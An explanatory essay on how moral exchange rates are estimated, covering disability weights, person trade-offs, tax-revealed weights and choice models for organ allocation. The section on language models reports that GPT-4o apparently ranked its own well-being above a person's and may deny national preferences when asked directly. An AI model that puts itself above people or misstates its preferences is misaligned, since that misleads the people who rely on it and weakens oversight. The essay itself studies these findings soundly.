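With full health at 0 and death at 10, the weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, so preventing one death is worth as much as preventing ten cases of the mildest illness. If death is at 5 instead, the weights double and five cases are enough. The rates between illnesses stay the same, so the second illness still counts twice as much as the first. But if we also move full health to 0.5, those rates change. The weights become about 0.11, 0.33 and 0.78, and the second illness counts three times as much as the first. All of these sets of weights fit comparisons between the three illnesses equally well.

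The Global Burden of Disease (GBD) project compares the harm that different diseases do around the world, measured in disability-adjusted life years. To calculate these, it multiplies the years that people live with an illness by that illness's disability weight, then adds the years that people lose by dying early. At a weight of 0.25, four years with an illness count as much as one lost year of life.

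The project's 2010 study used two steps to find the weights. First, people read short descriptions of two patients and said which one was healthier. A probit model, which is a version of Thurstone's, turned these answers into positions on an arbitrary scale. Second, people compared two health programmes. One had prevented 1,000 people from getting an illness that kills quickly, and the other had prevented a larger number from getting an illness that isn't fatal but causes lifelong problems. Someone who finds the programmes equally good when the second number is 4,000 accepts that

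1,000 × 1 = 4,000 × weight,

so the weight is 0.25. This calculation assumes that the benefits to different people add up and that both groups would otherwise have had equally long to live.

In practice the second programme helped 1,500, 2,000, 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 people. A person who would choose the first programme at 3,000 and the second at 5,000 gives the illness a weight between 0.2 and 0.33. These numbers can't narrow down a weight below 0.1, because even 10,000 cases would then be too few to match 1,000 deaths. A weight of 0.004 would require 250,000 cases. The investigator therefore has to use the paired comparisons to extend the scale from more serious illnesses down to mild ones.

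### How anchoring moves the weights

Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, repeated both steps online in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, using 255 health states. The paired comparisons gave fairly consistent results. People who saw the same pair twice gave the same answer about three-quarters of the time, and correlations between countries ranged from 0.86 to 0.94.

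The second step worked badly. Making the second programme almost seven times as large, from 1,500 people to 10,000, raised the share who chose it by only 12 percentage points among the least educated respondents and 19 points among the most educated. The answers also changed little with the severity of the illness. We would expect this if many people answered at random.

Haagsma and colleagues therefore took their anchors from the GBD study of 2010, which had published weights for 172 of the same states. They fitted a curve between their own positions and those weights, and used it to give every state a new weight, including those 172. The results run from 0.004 for mild anaemia to 0.677 for severe multiple sclerosis. As they point out, the study contains no new information about how Europeans weigh illness against death. For 82% of the shared states the new weight fell within the 2010 study's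 margin of uncertainty, but some agreement was to be expected, because they had fitted the curve to those same weights.

A Dutch study had the same limitation. In *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, Haagsma and Charalampous (2024) asked 3,994 people to make 18 comparisons each, covering 210 health states in total. They anchored the answers to the 2013 GBD weights and obtained weights from 0.007 for mildly impaired distance vision to 0.741 for admission to intensive care. The Dutch and European weights ranked the 140 shared states similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but 54% of the Dutch weights fell outside the European margins of uncertainty.

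Haagsma and Charalampous conclude that Dutch people value health states differently from other Europeans. That may be true, since the Dutch answers also differed somewhat from the others in the earlier study. But the two studies used different anchors, and some of the descriptions had changed. To find out how much of the difference comes from values, one could anchor both sets of comparisons to the same weights and include only the states with identical descriptions.

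A South Korean study gives a better idea of how much the anchoring method matters. Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, surveyed 5,916 people and calculated the weights in four ways. In the first, they simply added "full health" and "being dead" to the list of states that people compared. In the second, they anchored the comparisons with questions about deaths and illnesses, as the GBD study had. The third used ratings from 0 to 100, and the fourth used gambles between full health and immediate death. Some of the resulting weights were:

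| | GBD 2010 | Death and full health as compared items | Deaths against illnesses | Ratings | Gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mild short infection** | 0.005 | 0.111 | 0.232 | 0.221 | 0.208 |
| **Severe diarrhoea** | 0.281 | 0.614 | 0.348 | 0.485 | 0.366 |
| **Metastatic cancer** | 0.484 | 0.596 | 0.346 | 0.607 | 0.242 |
| **Terminal illness with medication** | 0.508 | 0.733 | 0.376 | 0.637 | 0.443 |

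One lost year of life is as bad as 200 years of mild infection under the GBD weights, nine years under the first Korean method, and about four years under the second.

The first two methods start from the same kind of comparisons, so most of the difference between them comes from the anchors. Under the first method, 30% of the states had a weight below 0.4, compared with 98.6% under the second, where every weight lay between 0.2 and 0.5. That range is probably so narrow because people's answers about deaths and illnesses varied too little with severity, as in the European study.

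Ock and colleagues prefer the first method, partly because it is simple and spreads the weights more evenly, but an even spread is not evidence that the weights are right. The method also gave a weight of 0.116 to a person with no problems in mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or mood, slightly more than it gave to a mild infection. The method also depends on how often people disagree about whether a very ill person is healthier than a dead one. Hardly anyone has a reason to disagree about that, so the distance from severe illness to death may mostly reflect careless answers.

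Weights vary even more when the experts and descriptions change along with the method. Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues (2014), in *Review of disability weight studies*, compared 22 studies and found weights for severe depression ranging from 0.147 to 0.83. Preventing a death is worth as much as preventing almost seven lifelong cases of severe depression at the lowest weight, but little more than one at the highest.

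### Whether "who is healthier?" is a moral question

According to *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, the 1996 GBD weights were supposed to reflect society's judgements about the value of averting different diseases. They came from a small group of health professionals, who answered questions about which patients to help. After much criticism, the project began asking a different group of people who was healthier.

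One of the earlier questions compared extending the lives of healthy people with extending the lives of people with a disabling condition. If a condition has a weight of 0.25, a year with it is worth 0.75 of a healthy year, so extending 1,000 healthy lives should be as good as extending 1,333 lives with the condition. Many people would reject this because they think disabled people have an equal claim to be kept alive. They could still agree that preventing 4,000 cases of the condition is as good as preventing 1,000 deaths. Their judgements about how bad the condition is and about whose life to save would imply different weights, though neither need be mistaken.

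The question "Who is healthier?" avoids this problem, because people can answer it without any view about who deserves help. But this makes the answers weaker evidence about moral value. In the European study, profound intellectual disability had a weight of 0.213, compared with at least 0.365 for chronic back pain. In the Dutch study, profound intellectual disability had a weight of only 0.076. Respondents may well have thought that someone with a severe intellectual disability can be quite healthy, which doesn't imply that they would rather prevent back pain.

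Critics of the GBD project have argued that health can't be separated from welfare, since the same symptom may be a minor nuisance in one society and a source of stigma in another. The project's researchers responded in 2010 by describing mainly symptoms and their effects on what people can do. King, Harper and colleagues (2018) noticed in *The impact of social and psychological consequences of disease* that some descriptions still included other things. For instance, the description of epilepsy mentioned anxiety about future seizures, while the one for asthma didn't mention anxiety.

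To see whether this mattered, they gave 1,592 people 36 descriptions and asked them to rate each patient's health from 0 to 100. Half the participants saw each description with a psychological, social or family consequence, and half saw it without. Adding the consequence lowered the average rating by only 0.78 points. The effect was about 1.7 points for the mildest conditions, and 2.1 points when the added detail was about raising children. Ratings for some descriptions changed more, falling by 9.1 points for a moderate brain injury and rising by 5.2 for kidney dialysis.

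So people seem to largely separate health from welfare, at least when asked for ratings. Using the weights as exchange rates requires a further moral premise, that we should prevent as much loss of health as possible, whoever suffers it. A government may have good reasons to accept that premise, but a survey about who is healthier can't provide them.

### Trading people against people

In a person trade-off, respondents directly compare the value of helping different groups. They say how many people of one kind a programme would have to help to be as good as a programme that helps a fixed number of another kind. The answer is already an exchange rate, so it doesn't need a separate anchor.

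If the answers are real exchange rates, the rate from A to B times the rate from B to C should equal the rate from A to C. Dolan and Tsuchiya (2003), in *The person trade-off method and the transitivity principle*, tested this in interviews with 130 people in York. Each person imagined that groups of 5-, 20-, 35-, 55- and 70-year-olds would die within days, and ranked the groups by who should get five more years of life. They then made trade-offs between the groups they had ranked first, third and fifth.

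In one version, respondents judged on average that helping 59 people from the third-ranked group was as good as helping 100 from the fifth, and that helping 52 from the first was as good as helping 100 from the third. If these answers were consistent, helping about 31 people from the first group (59 × 0.52) would be as good as helping 100 from the fifth. But when respondents compared the first and fifth groups directly, their average answer was 43.

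Respondents may have paid attention to the difference between the two numbers as well as their ratio. Helping 31 people instead of 100 means 69 fewer people benefit, which may have felt like too many. If so, the inconsistency should be worse with larger groups, and it generally was when the questions started from 1,000 people.

Dolan and Tsuchiya found that the averages fitted much better once they excluded people who broke a weaker rule. This rule says that people should give up more to help their first choice instead of their last than to help either their first choice instead of the middle group or the middle group instead of their last choice. But the improvement is partly automatic. The predicted answer is the product of the two answers that involve the middle group. Written as ratios, both are at most 1, so their product can't be larger than either. Anyone who breaks the weaker rule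 must therefore have given a direct answer at least as high as the predicted one. Excluding these people removes only errors in that direction, which brings the average closer to the prediction even if the remaining people are no more consistent. Very few individual respondents came close to the predicted answer.

This matters for disability weights because researchers often chain such answers. They ask people to compare a mild illness with a severe one, and the severe one with death, then multiply the two answers. If a person doesn't treat the numbers as ratios, the weight calculated for the mild illness will depend on which illness comes in between.

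The method also assumes that benefits to different people add up. At the European weight of 0.004, preventing 250 lifelong cases of mild anaemia is as good as preventing one death. Some people would deny that any number of such cases could outweigh a death, and the calculation cannot represent their answers. In *When are person tradeoffs valid?*, Doctor, Miyamoto and Bleichrodt (2009) worked out assumptions that would justify the usual uses of the method, but found only limited support for them in an experiment.

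*Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol* (Peasgood, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) discusses further problems in planning an Australian survey on whether children's health should count for more than adults'. If patients differ only in age, respondents may give age more importance than they would in a realistic case. Some respondents always choose the same group, whatever the numbers. Researchers have sometimes dropped them and sometimes assigned them an exchange rate beyond the last one they were asked about, although their answers only establish a limit on that rate.

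A few extreme answers can also dominate the average. Suppose nine people say preventing one death is as good as two cures, and a tenth says it is as good as 1,000. The average number of cures is about 102, which gives a weight of 0.01. Converting each answer to a weight before averaging gives 0.45, and the median answer gives 0.5. Researchers should therefore report the individual answers, or at least state which average they used.

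An alternative is to ask people about their own lives. In a time trade-off, someone might say that ten years of blindness would be as good for them as eight years of full health, which gives blindness a weight of 0.2. Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues note in *Trading people versus trading time* (2005) that person trade-offs produce different values. Some researchers think this is because people care about fairness when they choose between patients. If they are right, the two kinds of question measure different things, and a time trade-off is a poor substitute when we want to know how people would share out treatment.

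### Trading aspects of well-being

In *What Do People Want?* (2025), the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and colleagues asked 896 Americans to make trade-offs between different aspects of life, including health, income, family, dignity and rights. In *Climbing Stairs or Supporting Democracy* (2025), Steigman gives the example of giving up the ability to climb a flight of stairs for the assurance that one's country upholds democratic freedoms. Respondents' trade-offs followed consistent patterns even when their personal experiences differed a lot.

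Such answers can provide exchange rates without using money or death as a common measure. Suppose someone would accept a fall of 4 points in their ability to climb stairs, on a scale from 0 to 100, in return for a rise of 2 points in the freedom of their country. Near their present situation, a point of freedom is then worth two points of mobility. The rate depends on what a point means on each scale, so an investigator should describe the actual changes, such as needing to rest halfway up the stairs or losing the right to protest. The investigator also shouldn't apply the rate to large changes, because a person who would accept a little more difficulty climbing stairs for slightly freer elections may not be willing to lose the use of their legs for a perfect democracy.

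It is less clear whether these are moral exchange rates. Someone may value democracy because it protects them, or because they think everyone is entitled to it. They may also choose democracy to express support for it, since their survey answer won't reduce their actual mobility. One way to separate these motives is to ask the same person what they would choose for themselves and what they would choose for a stranger. If they give democracy more weight when choosing for the stranger, they probably aren't thinking only of their own well-being.

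### Trading money against pain

Experimenters can make the trade-offs real so that participants' answers have consequences. In *Harm to Others Outweighs Harm to Self in Moral Decision Making* (2014), the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and colleagues had participants choose between options that paired different amounts of money with different numbers of painful electric shocks. The participant always received the money, but the shocks went to the participant in some choices and to an anonymous stranger in others.

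The analysis gave each person two numbers, κ for their own shocks and another κ for the stranger's. The value of the option with more money and more shocks is

(1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks.

The person is indifferent when this is zero, so the price they put on one shock is κ / (1 − κ). For example, if κ is 0.2 for their own shocks and 0.25 for the stranger's, the prices are 25 pence and 33 pence. The money goes to the same person in both cases, so we can use it as a common unit, and this person counts a shock to the stranger 1.33 times as much as a shock to themselves.

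Most participants put a higher price on the stranger's pain than on their own. It would be surprising if they cared more about a stranger than about themselves, and there are other explanations. They couldn't feel how much the shocks hurt the other person, so they may have been cautious. They may also have wanted to look good to the experimenters, even though the stranger never learned who they were.

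Money earned by hurting someone may also be worth less to people than money earned by enduring pain. If so, money isn't a common unit, and we can't divide one price by the other. Crockett and colleagues later found some evidence for this in *Moral Transgressions Corrupt Neural Representations of Value* (2017), where a brain region that responds to rewards responded less to money gained from a stranger's pain.

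In *Harm to Self Outweighs Benefit to Others in Moral Decision Making* (2017), Lukas Volz and colleagues helped to distinguish between these explanations by changing who got the money. Their participants again gave up money to spare a stranger pain, but were very reluctant to take shocks so that the stranger could earn money. This doesn't fit the idea that people generally care more about strangers than about themselves. The participants seem to have followed something closer to a rule against profiting from another person's pain, which a single exchange rate between their own pain and the stranger's would leave out.

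### The weights implied by a tax system

The same reasoning has been applied to governments. A tax system takes money from some people and gives it to others, so economists work out how much weight an extra dollar for each group would need for the existing system to be the best available. This is called the inverse-optimum method because it reverses the usual theory, which starts with the weights and works out the best taxes.

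The top tax rate provides a simple example. Suppose that a small increase would take one more dollar from high earners if they didn't change their behaviour. In fact they will work a little less or find ways to report less income, and the government will lose some of the tax they already pay. If the current rate is the best one, the harm of taking the dollar must exactly balance the value of the revenue that remains. In a standard model without income effects, the weight on a dollar in high earners' hands, compared with a dollar of public revenue, is therefore

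g = 1 − a × e × t / (1 − t).

Here t is the top tax rate, and e is the percentage by which reported income rises when people keep 1% more of each extra dollar. The number a is high earners' average income divided by the part of it that is taxed at the top rate. If they earn $300,000 on average and the top rate starts at $100,000, a is 300,000 / 200,000 = 1.5.

If the top tax rate is 50% and e is 0.25, g is 0.625, so a dollar for high earners counts for about 63 cents. If e is 0.5, g falls to 0.25. If e is 0.8, g is −0.2, and the government would be acting as if it were good to make high earners poorer even when nobody else benefits. The tax system is the same in all three cases. Economists disagree about e, so they will also disagree about which values the system reveals.

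François Bourguignon and Amedeo Spadaro applied the method to France in *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences* (2012). They suggested checking whether the implied weights have basic properties, such as never being negative. If the weights fail, the tax system may be bad, or the assumptions about behaviour may be wrong.

In *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights*, Nathaniel Hendren (2020) estimated that a dollar of benefit to poor Americans should count roughly one and a half to two times as much as a dollar to rich ones. But Hendren mainly treats the weights as the prices of moving money between income groups through taxes. They can then be used to check whether a policy helps the poor more cheaply than a tax cut would. This use doesn't assume that the tax system expresses good values.

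Benjamin Lockwood and Matthew Weinzierl were more doubtful about reading values from taxes. In *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy* (2016), they applied this method to American taxes from 1979 to 2010. They concluded that the results either undermine the method's moral relevance or challenge assumptions that economists routinely make when evaluating policies.

Many factors besides moral weights can explain a tax system. Rich people may have more influence over legislators, and legislators may be wrong about how people respond to taxes. Voters may also think that people deserve to keep what they earn. The method would represent this belief as a higher weight on the welfare of the rich, even if voters don't care more about rich people. An experimenter can separate such explanations for one person in a laboratory by varying the choices. A country has only one tax system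 at a time, so the evidence for any particular explanation is much weaker.

### Exchange rates in language models

Researchers can ask a language model far more questions than any person would answer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models pairs of outcomes and told them to reply only with the letter of the one they preferred. They repeated each question with the options in both orders and fitted Thurstone's model to the answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

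To find exchange rates, they varied the number of units of each good, such as lives saved in a particular country, and fitted the curve

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of lives and each country has its own a and b. On this curve, every doubling adds the same amount of value, so going from 1 life to 2 adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Two numbers of lives are equally good when their values are equal. If a is the same for the United States and Japan, the number of American lives that are worth one Japanese life is

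e^((b for Japan − b for the United States) / a).

If a differs between the countries, the rate depends on how many lives are at stake, as it did in the war dilemma.

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, treated one Japanese life as worth about ten American lives. The model also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, it may deny preferring people from one country to people from another.

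The ten-to-one rate depends heavily on a, which measures how strongly the choices respond to the number of lives. If a is 1 and the gap between the two values of b is 2.3, the rate is 10. With the same gap, the rate would be about 3 if a were 2, and about 100 if a were 0.5. A model whose choices depended on the names of countries but largely not on the numbers would therefore appear to have an extreme exchange rate. Many of the European respondents also paid little attention to numbers, but that isn't evidence that they had unusual views about death. Direct questions would help to check the rate. If it is ten to one, the model should choose one Japanese life over five American lives, but twenty American lives over one Japanese life.

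Even a rate that passed this check might not affect anything else the model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, and the fitted values predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version of each task, the model had ranked that outcome highly, such as saving people of a favoured nationality. In the other, the outcome came from the bottom third of the model's ranking.

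The models did not write measurably better when more was at stake, though we might expect them to if they cared about these outcomes. Other language models judged the texts without knowing which outcome was attached, and they preferred the text for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Texts written to save 1,000 people were no better than texts written for a competition with nothing at stake. The models were able to improve, since the judges preferred their texts 76.8% of the time when the instructions stressed how important it was to do well. The texts got worse when the sponsor would fund something harmful.

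Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices don't show that a model has desires that motivate it. Their experiment supports this for writing quality, although they didn't test the most advanced models. The exchange rates could still be meaningful. An editor who much prefers cancer research to opera may edit equally well for either sponsor, but would reveal the preference if asked where to donate. Zhou and Ackerman mention a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' donation advice matched their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. A fitted exchange rate between lives may therefore matter most when a model has to recommend who should get help.

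## Estimating the weights of morally relevant features

Trade-off questions become impractical when cases differ in many ways. Two people who need a kidney may differ in how many years of life they would gain, how many people depend on them, how long they have waited and how much they drink. With six features, asking about every pair would take 15 series of questions. Researchers therefore usually show people full descriptions of two patients, ask who should get the kidney, and work out from many such choices how much each feature counts.

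### The logistic model

The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model with one change. Each patient's position on the scale is now a weighted sum of features, for example

value = 0.1 × (years of life gained) + 0.5 × (dependants),

and the chance that a person chooses patient A over patient B is

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(value of A − value of B)).

Suppose A would gain ten more years than B, and B has two more dependants. Ten years add 1 to A's value and two dependants add 1 to B's, so the patients' values are equal and the person chooses each patient half the time. One dependant therefore counts as much as five years of life. If B has only one more dependant, A's value is 0.5 higher and the person chooses A 62% of the time.

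The investigator infers the weights from the person's choices. If the person picks a patient with one extra dependant 62% of the time when nothing else differs, the weight of a dependant is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.5. If the person picks a patient with ten extra years 73% of the time, the logarithm is about 1, which gives a weight of 0.1 per year. Real pairs differ in several features at once, so a computer searches for the weights that make the person's answers most probable.

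A feature's weight depends on the units used as well as on how much the feature matters. The weight on life gained, for example, is 0.1 per year but 1 per decade. Weights also shrink when people answer less consistently. Someone with weights of 0.05 and 0.25 has the same exchange rate of five years per dependant, but would choose A in the last example only 56% of the time. Comparing people's exchange rates is therefore safer than comparing their raw weights.

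### Missing and overlapping features

Suppose that in every pair, the patient who would gain ten more years also has one more dependant. With the weights above, that patient scores 1.5 higher. Weights of 0.15 per year and nothing per dependant would give the same difference, and so would nothing per year and 1.5 per dependant. Weights of 0.2 and −0.5 would also fit, although they count dependants against a patient. More pairs of the same kind can't show which weights are right. If the features are only partly correlated, the data identify the weights, but a few answers can change the estimates a great deal.

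An investigator who left dependants out of this study would estimate a weight of 0.15 per year, 50% above the true weight. The model would predict well until it was applied to a patient with many years to gain and no dependants. Leaving out a feature unrelated to the others does less damage, because its influence acts like random error, which shrinks the remaining weights but roughly preserves their ratios.

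With hypothetical patients, the investigator can combine features at random so that they aren't correlated. But people may still read one feature as a sign of another. Someone who learns only a patient's age will probably guess how long the patient has to live, and the estimated weight on age will then include some of the weight on remaining years of life. Stating both features helps, as long as the combinations remain believable.

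### From self-driving cars to kidneys

In 2018 Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results of the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not spare everyone. The dilemmas varied the number, age, sex and other characteristics of the passengers and pedestrians, and visitors made about 40 million decisions. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues used the answers of 1.3 million visitors to build a voting system. They fitted weights for each person, then averaged them so that any new dilemma could be decided without holding a vote. Richard Kim and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model, which can estimate a person's weights from a few answers by also using other people's answers.

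Rachel Freedman and colleagues applied similar methods to kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), they asked people to compare eight kinds of patient, who differed in age, drinking and health, and used the answers to give each kind a Bradley-Terry score. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then uses the scores only to choose between ways of reaching that number. They had not asked people whether two patients of one kind should come before three of another, so they thought it wrong to let the scores decide such questions.

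The scores came from pooling everyone's answers. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) points out that the algorithm will therefore always save a patient of the top-scoring kind over one of the next kind, even though some respondents may have disagreed.

### The additive fallacy

A weighted sum assumes that a feature makes the same difference in every case. *The additive fallacy* (Kagan, 1988) attacked a similar assumption in moral philosophy. One argument Kagan questioned was James Rachels's comparison of two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Smith seems no worse than Jones, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

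This conclusion follows only if the difference between killing and letting die matters equally everywhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan argued that such reasoning treats the moral status of an act as the sum of separate contributions from its features. He objected that killing might seem far worse than letting die in another equally well-matched pair of cases, and the same reasoning would then prove the opposite. He also asked why the contributions should add rather than, say, multiply. Self-defence could work like a multiplier. Killing an innocent stranger seems much worse than letting one die, but if the stranger is trying to murder you, both may be permissible and the difference disappears.

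If Kagan is right, a fitted weight may be an average that is wrong in every case. For example, someone might give a dependant a weight of 1 when the patients are under 50 and 0 when they are older. In pairs that differ only by one dependant, they would pick the patient with the dependant 73% of the time when both patients are under 50 and 50% of the time when both are older. If half the pairs are of each kind, the overall figure is 62%, and a linear model will assign a weight of just under 0.5 for patients of all ages.

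The investigator can fix this by adding a separate term for young patients with dependants, but must first know that the term is needed. Six features form 15 pairs and 20 features form 190, so testing every pair takes many more answers.

Brown's *The Significance of Value Additivity* (2020) defends the view that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. His main example is the view, inspired by Kant, that happiness makes things better if a person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Suppose a happy virtuous person has a value of 10, an unhappy virtuous one 5, an unhappy vicious one −5 and a happy vicious one −10. Happiness adds 5 for the virtuous person and subtracts 5 for the vicious one, so no single weight on happiness can be right. Brown replies that being virtuous and being happy are overlapping parts of the situation, because both include the fact that the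 person is virtuous or happy. Adding their values counts this shared fact twice. If we divide the situation into parts that don't overlap, we can nearly always find values for them that add up to any values we choose for the wholes.

This reply defends addition but not the typical linear model, which adds up a short list of ordinary features. An investigator who allowed a separate feature for every combination of these could fit any set of judgements. The result would be like Nozick's "gimmicky" function, which merely repeats a person's verdicts.

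Ordinary features sometimes seem to combine this simply, though whether they do is an empirical question. Hommers and Anderson cite several studies that supported a simple rule for punishment, in which people average the offender's intent and the damage done. Choosing between patients may be more complicated because it involves more features, some of them controversial.

### How people say they decide

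In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public. They asked each participant to imagine advising a hospital on its rules for allocating kidneys, to say which features of patients should count, and to choose between the two patients in each of three pairs while explaining their reasoning.

Half of the participants used thresholds or other nonlinear rules. One person cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two. Some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Two participants said that dependent children matter only if the children or the patient is young, which is the kind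 of interaction Kagan had in mind.

One participant looked at years of life first and considered dependants only if the years were close. Such a rule can defeat any scale, linear or not. Suppose "close" means a difference of five years or less, and there are three patients:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependants |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 2 |
| **B** | 14 | 1 |
| **C** | 18 | 0 |

The person chooses patient A over B and B over C because the years are close in each pair and the first patient has more dependants. But they choose C over A because a gap of eight years is not close. They produced this cycle by consistently following a rule they could explain.

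Other participants did something much closer to a weighted sum, giving each patient points for favourable features and more points for the important ones. When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said weighing up the features best matched their own approach. They could say which features weighed more, but not by how much.

People also had different reasons for using the same feature. Some thought a long wait made a transplant more urgent, some considered how long the patient had suffered, and some thought it was fair to help whoever had waited longest. They might all give waiting time the same weight. But if a new treatment made waiting painless, those who cared about suffering would presumably lower that weight, while those who cared about fairness would not.

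Twenty interviews can't show how common each rule is, and people may describe their reasoning as neater than it was. One can check their descriptions by testing whether a model predicts choices better with those rules built in.

### What predictive accuracy shows

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) built such a model in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. It applies a separate function to each feature, then adds up the results and compares the two patients. For someone who cares only whether a patient has dependants, the function for dependants is 0 for none and 1 for any other number. The function for one feature can also depend on another feature, so that years of life might count only for patients without dependants.

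Cousins and colleagues derive this form from conditions on how likely a person is to choose each option. The order in which the patients appear must not matter, and how often a person chooses patient A over C must follow from how often they choose A over B and B over C. Together with some technical conditions, this gives every patient a position on a scale. If the effect of changing two features also follows from the effects of changing each one alone, that position is a sum of functions, one for each feature. The linear model also requires each function to be a straight line.

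They tested the model on 55 people who had made many kidney decisions in two earlier studies. They fitted a separate model to each person, using 70% of the answers, and predicted the rest. They also simulated five people who followed rules like those from the interviews, with 1,000 answers each. The models predicted the following shares of choices correctly:

| Model | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Simulated people |
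|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear (logistic)** | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| **Decision tree** | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| **Neural network** | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| **Two-stage** | 90% | 90% | 89% |

For the real people, the linear model did almost as well as the two-stage model. This is some evidence that thresholds and interactions aren't important, particularly as the neural network could have learned them and did slightly worse. But flexible models need a lot of data, and the simulations show that a wrong model may be almost as accurate as the right one.

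One simulated person gave a point to the patient who would gain more years, a point to any patient with dependants and a point to any patient who had waited more than six years. The simulation then added random error to the difference in points. The linear model, which has no thresholds, predicted 74% of this person's choices correctly, and the two-stage model predicted 76%. Because of the random error, even someone who knew the rule would predict only 84% of choices correctly when the patients were one point apart.

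Cousins and colleagues look most closely at one real participant, who seemed to care about years of life only if a patient had no dependants, and much more about the first dependant than the second. This pattern appeared in the two-stage model but not in the linear one. The two-stage model's accuracy was 78% and the linear model's was 76%, a smaller difference than one would get by dividing the same answers differently between fitting and testing. The pattern may be real, but the difference in accuracy is too small to establish it.

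High accuracy shows that a model has captured regularities in the kinds of cases it was tested on, but not that it describes how the person reasons, because different reasons often favour the same patient. The most useful questions are those for which rival models predict different choices. Suppose two patients need a kidney. The first has five dependants, while the second has one and would gain 15 more years of life than the first. With weights of 0.5 per dependant and 0.1 per year, the first patient should get the kidney. Someone who considers whether a patient has dependants, but not how many, would choose the second because of the extra years. If a study never shows more than two dependants, these two views may be hard to tell apart.

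### Choosing the next question

Active learning uses earlier answers to choose questions that are likely to be informative. Suppose the investigator thinks that a dependant could be worth anything from zero to ten years of life, with every value equally likely. Asking whether one dependant outweighs nine years gives only 0.47 bits of expected information, because there is a 90% chance that the answer will be "no". Asking about five years gives one bit, and either answer halves the range.

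When answers contain random error, the investigator can choose the question with the highest value of

(uncertainty about the answer now) − (average uncertainty if the weights were known).

The second term rules out questions whose answers would be hard to predict even if the weights were known. If two patients are identical, nobody can predict which one the person will pick, even knowing the weights, so the expected information is zero.

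Active learning can backfire because each question depends on the answers before it. If a dependant is worth seven years to someone and they answer the first question wrongly, simple halving will search only between zero and five and end up near five, however accurate the later answers are. Methods that allow for mistakes can recover, but they need extra questions. Informative questions also tend to be close calls, on which people are more likely to contradict themselves.

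Keswani and colleagues tested this in 2024 simulations that compared two kinds of active learning with randomly chosen questions. Active learning did better when the simulated people's weights stayed the same. When there were ten features and the weights changed after 20 or 30 questions, it often did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse. With five features, a Bayesian version usually recovered after the change.

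The Bayesian version kept its advantage when people had fixed weights and made random mistakes, but lost most of it when their weights varied from question to question. The advantage also shrank when the investigator had left out features or assumed the wrong kind of formula. For example, a question that best separates two sets of linear weights may not help reveal a threshold. It therefore helps to set aside some randomly chosen questions to test the finished model.

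### Weights for a whole transplant system

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, used active learning and tested the results on random questions. Their 26 respondents, from academic communities, compared possible outcomes for the whole American heart transplant system rather than individual patients. In one example, the second option had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than the first, but also 95 fewer transplants, and 55 fewer for patients from disadvantaged communities.

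Each answer rules out some weights, just as each choice between soldiers and civilians ruled out some exchange rates. The algorithm uses up to 30 questions to narrow the possible weights quickly, then switches to a slower method that is sure to finish. Respondents needed 17 to 74 questions, about 40 on average. The researchers excluded people who gave up early, so the results may describe unusually patient respondents.

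The average weights were 0.37 for years of life gained per donated heart, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, 0.12 for the overall transplant rate, 0.10 for the rate among patients who are biologically hard to match, 0.09 for the rate among patients from disadvantaged communities and 0.04 for keeping travel distances short. These weights apply to outcomes that the researchers had rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so dividing one weight by another doesn't give a trade-off in the original units, such as miles of travel per year of life.

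On ten further random questions, each respondent's own weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80% excluding answers of "too close to call". Zilberstein and colleagues also tested whether people could describe something that a linear formula missed. Thirteen respondents had explained some of their choices, and three language models tried to predict their answers from these explanations and their earlier choices. The best attempt predicted 79.2% of the answers correctly, against 82.3% for the linear weights, a difference of four answers out of 130. The explanations didn't improve the predictions, but this is only weak evidence that people decide by adding up weights.

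The researchers also had a practical reason to assume a linear formula. They proved that if people's values could take any form in which more of each good is never worse, the information needed to find the best outcome could grow exponentially with the number of goals.

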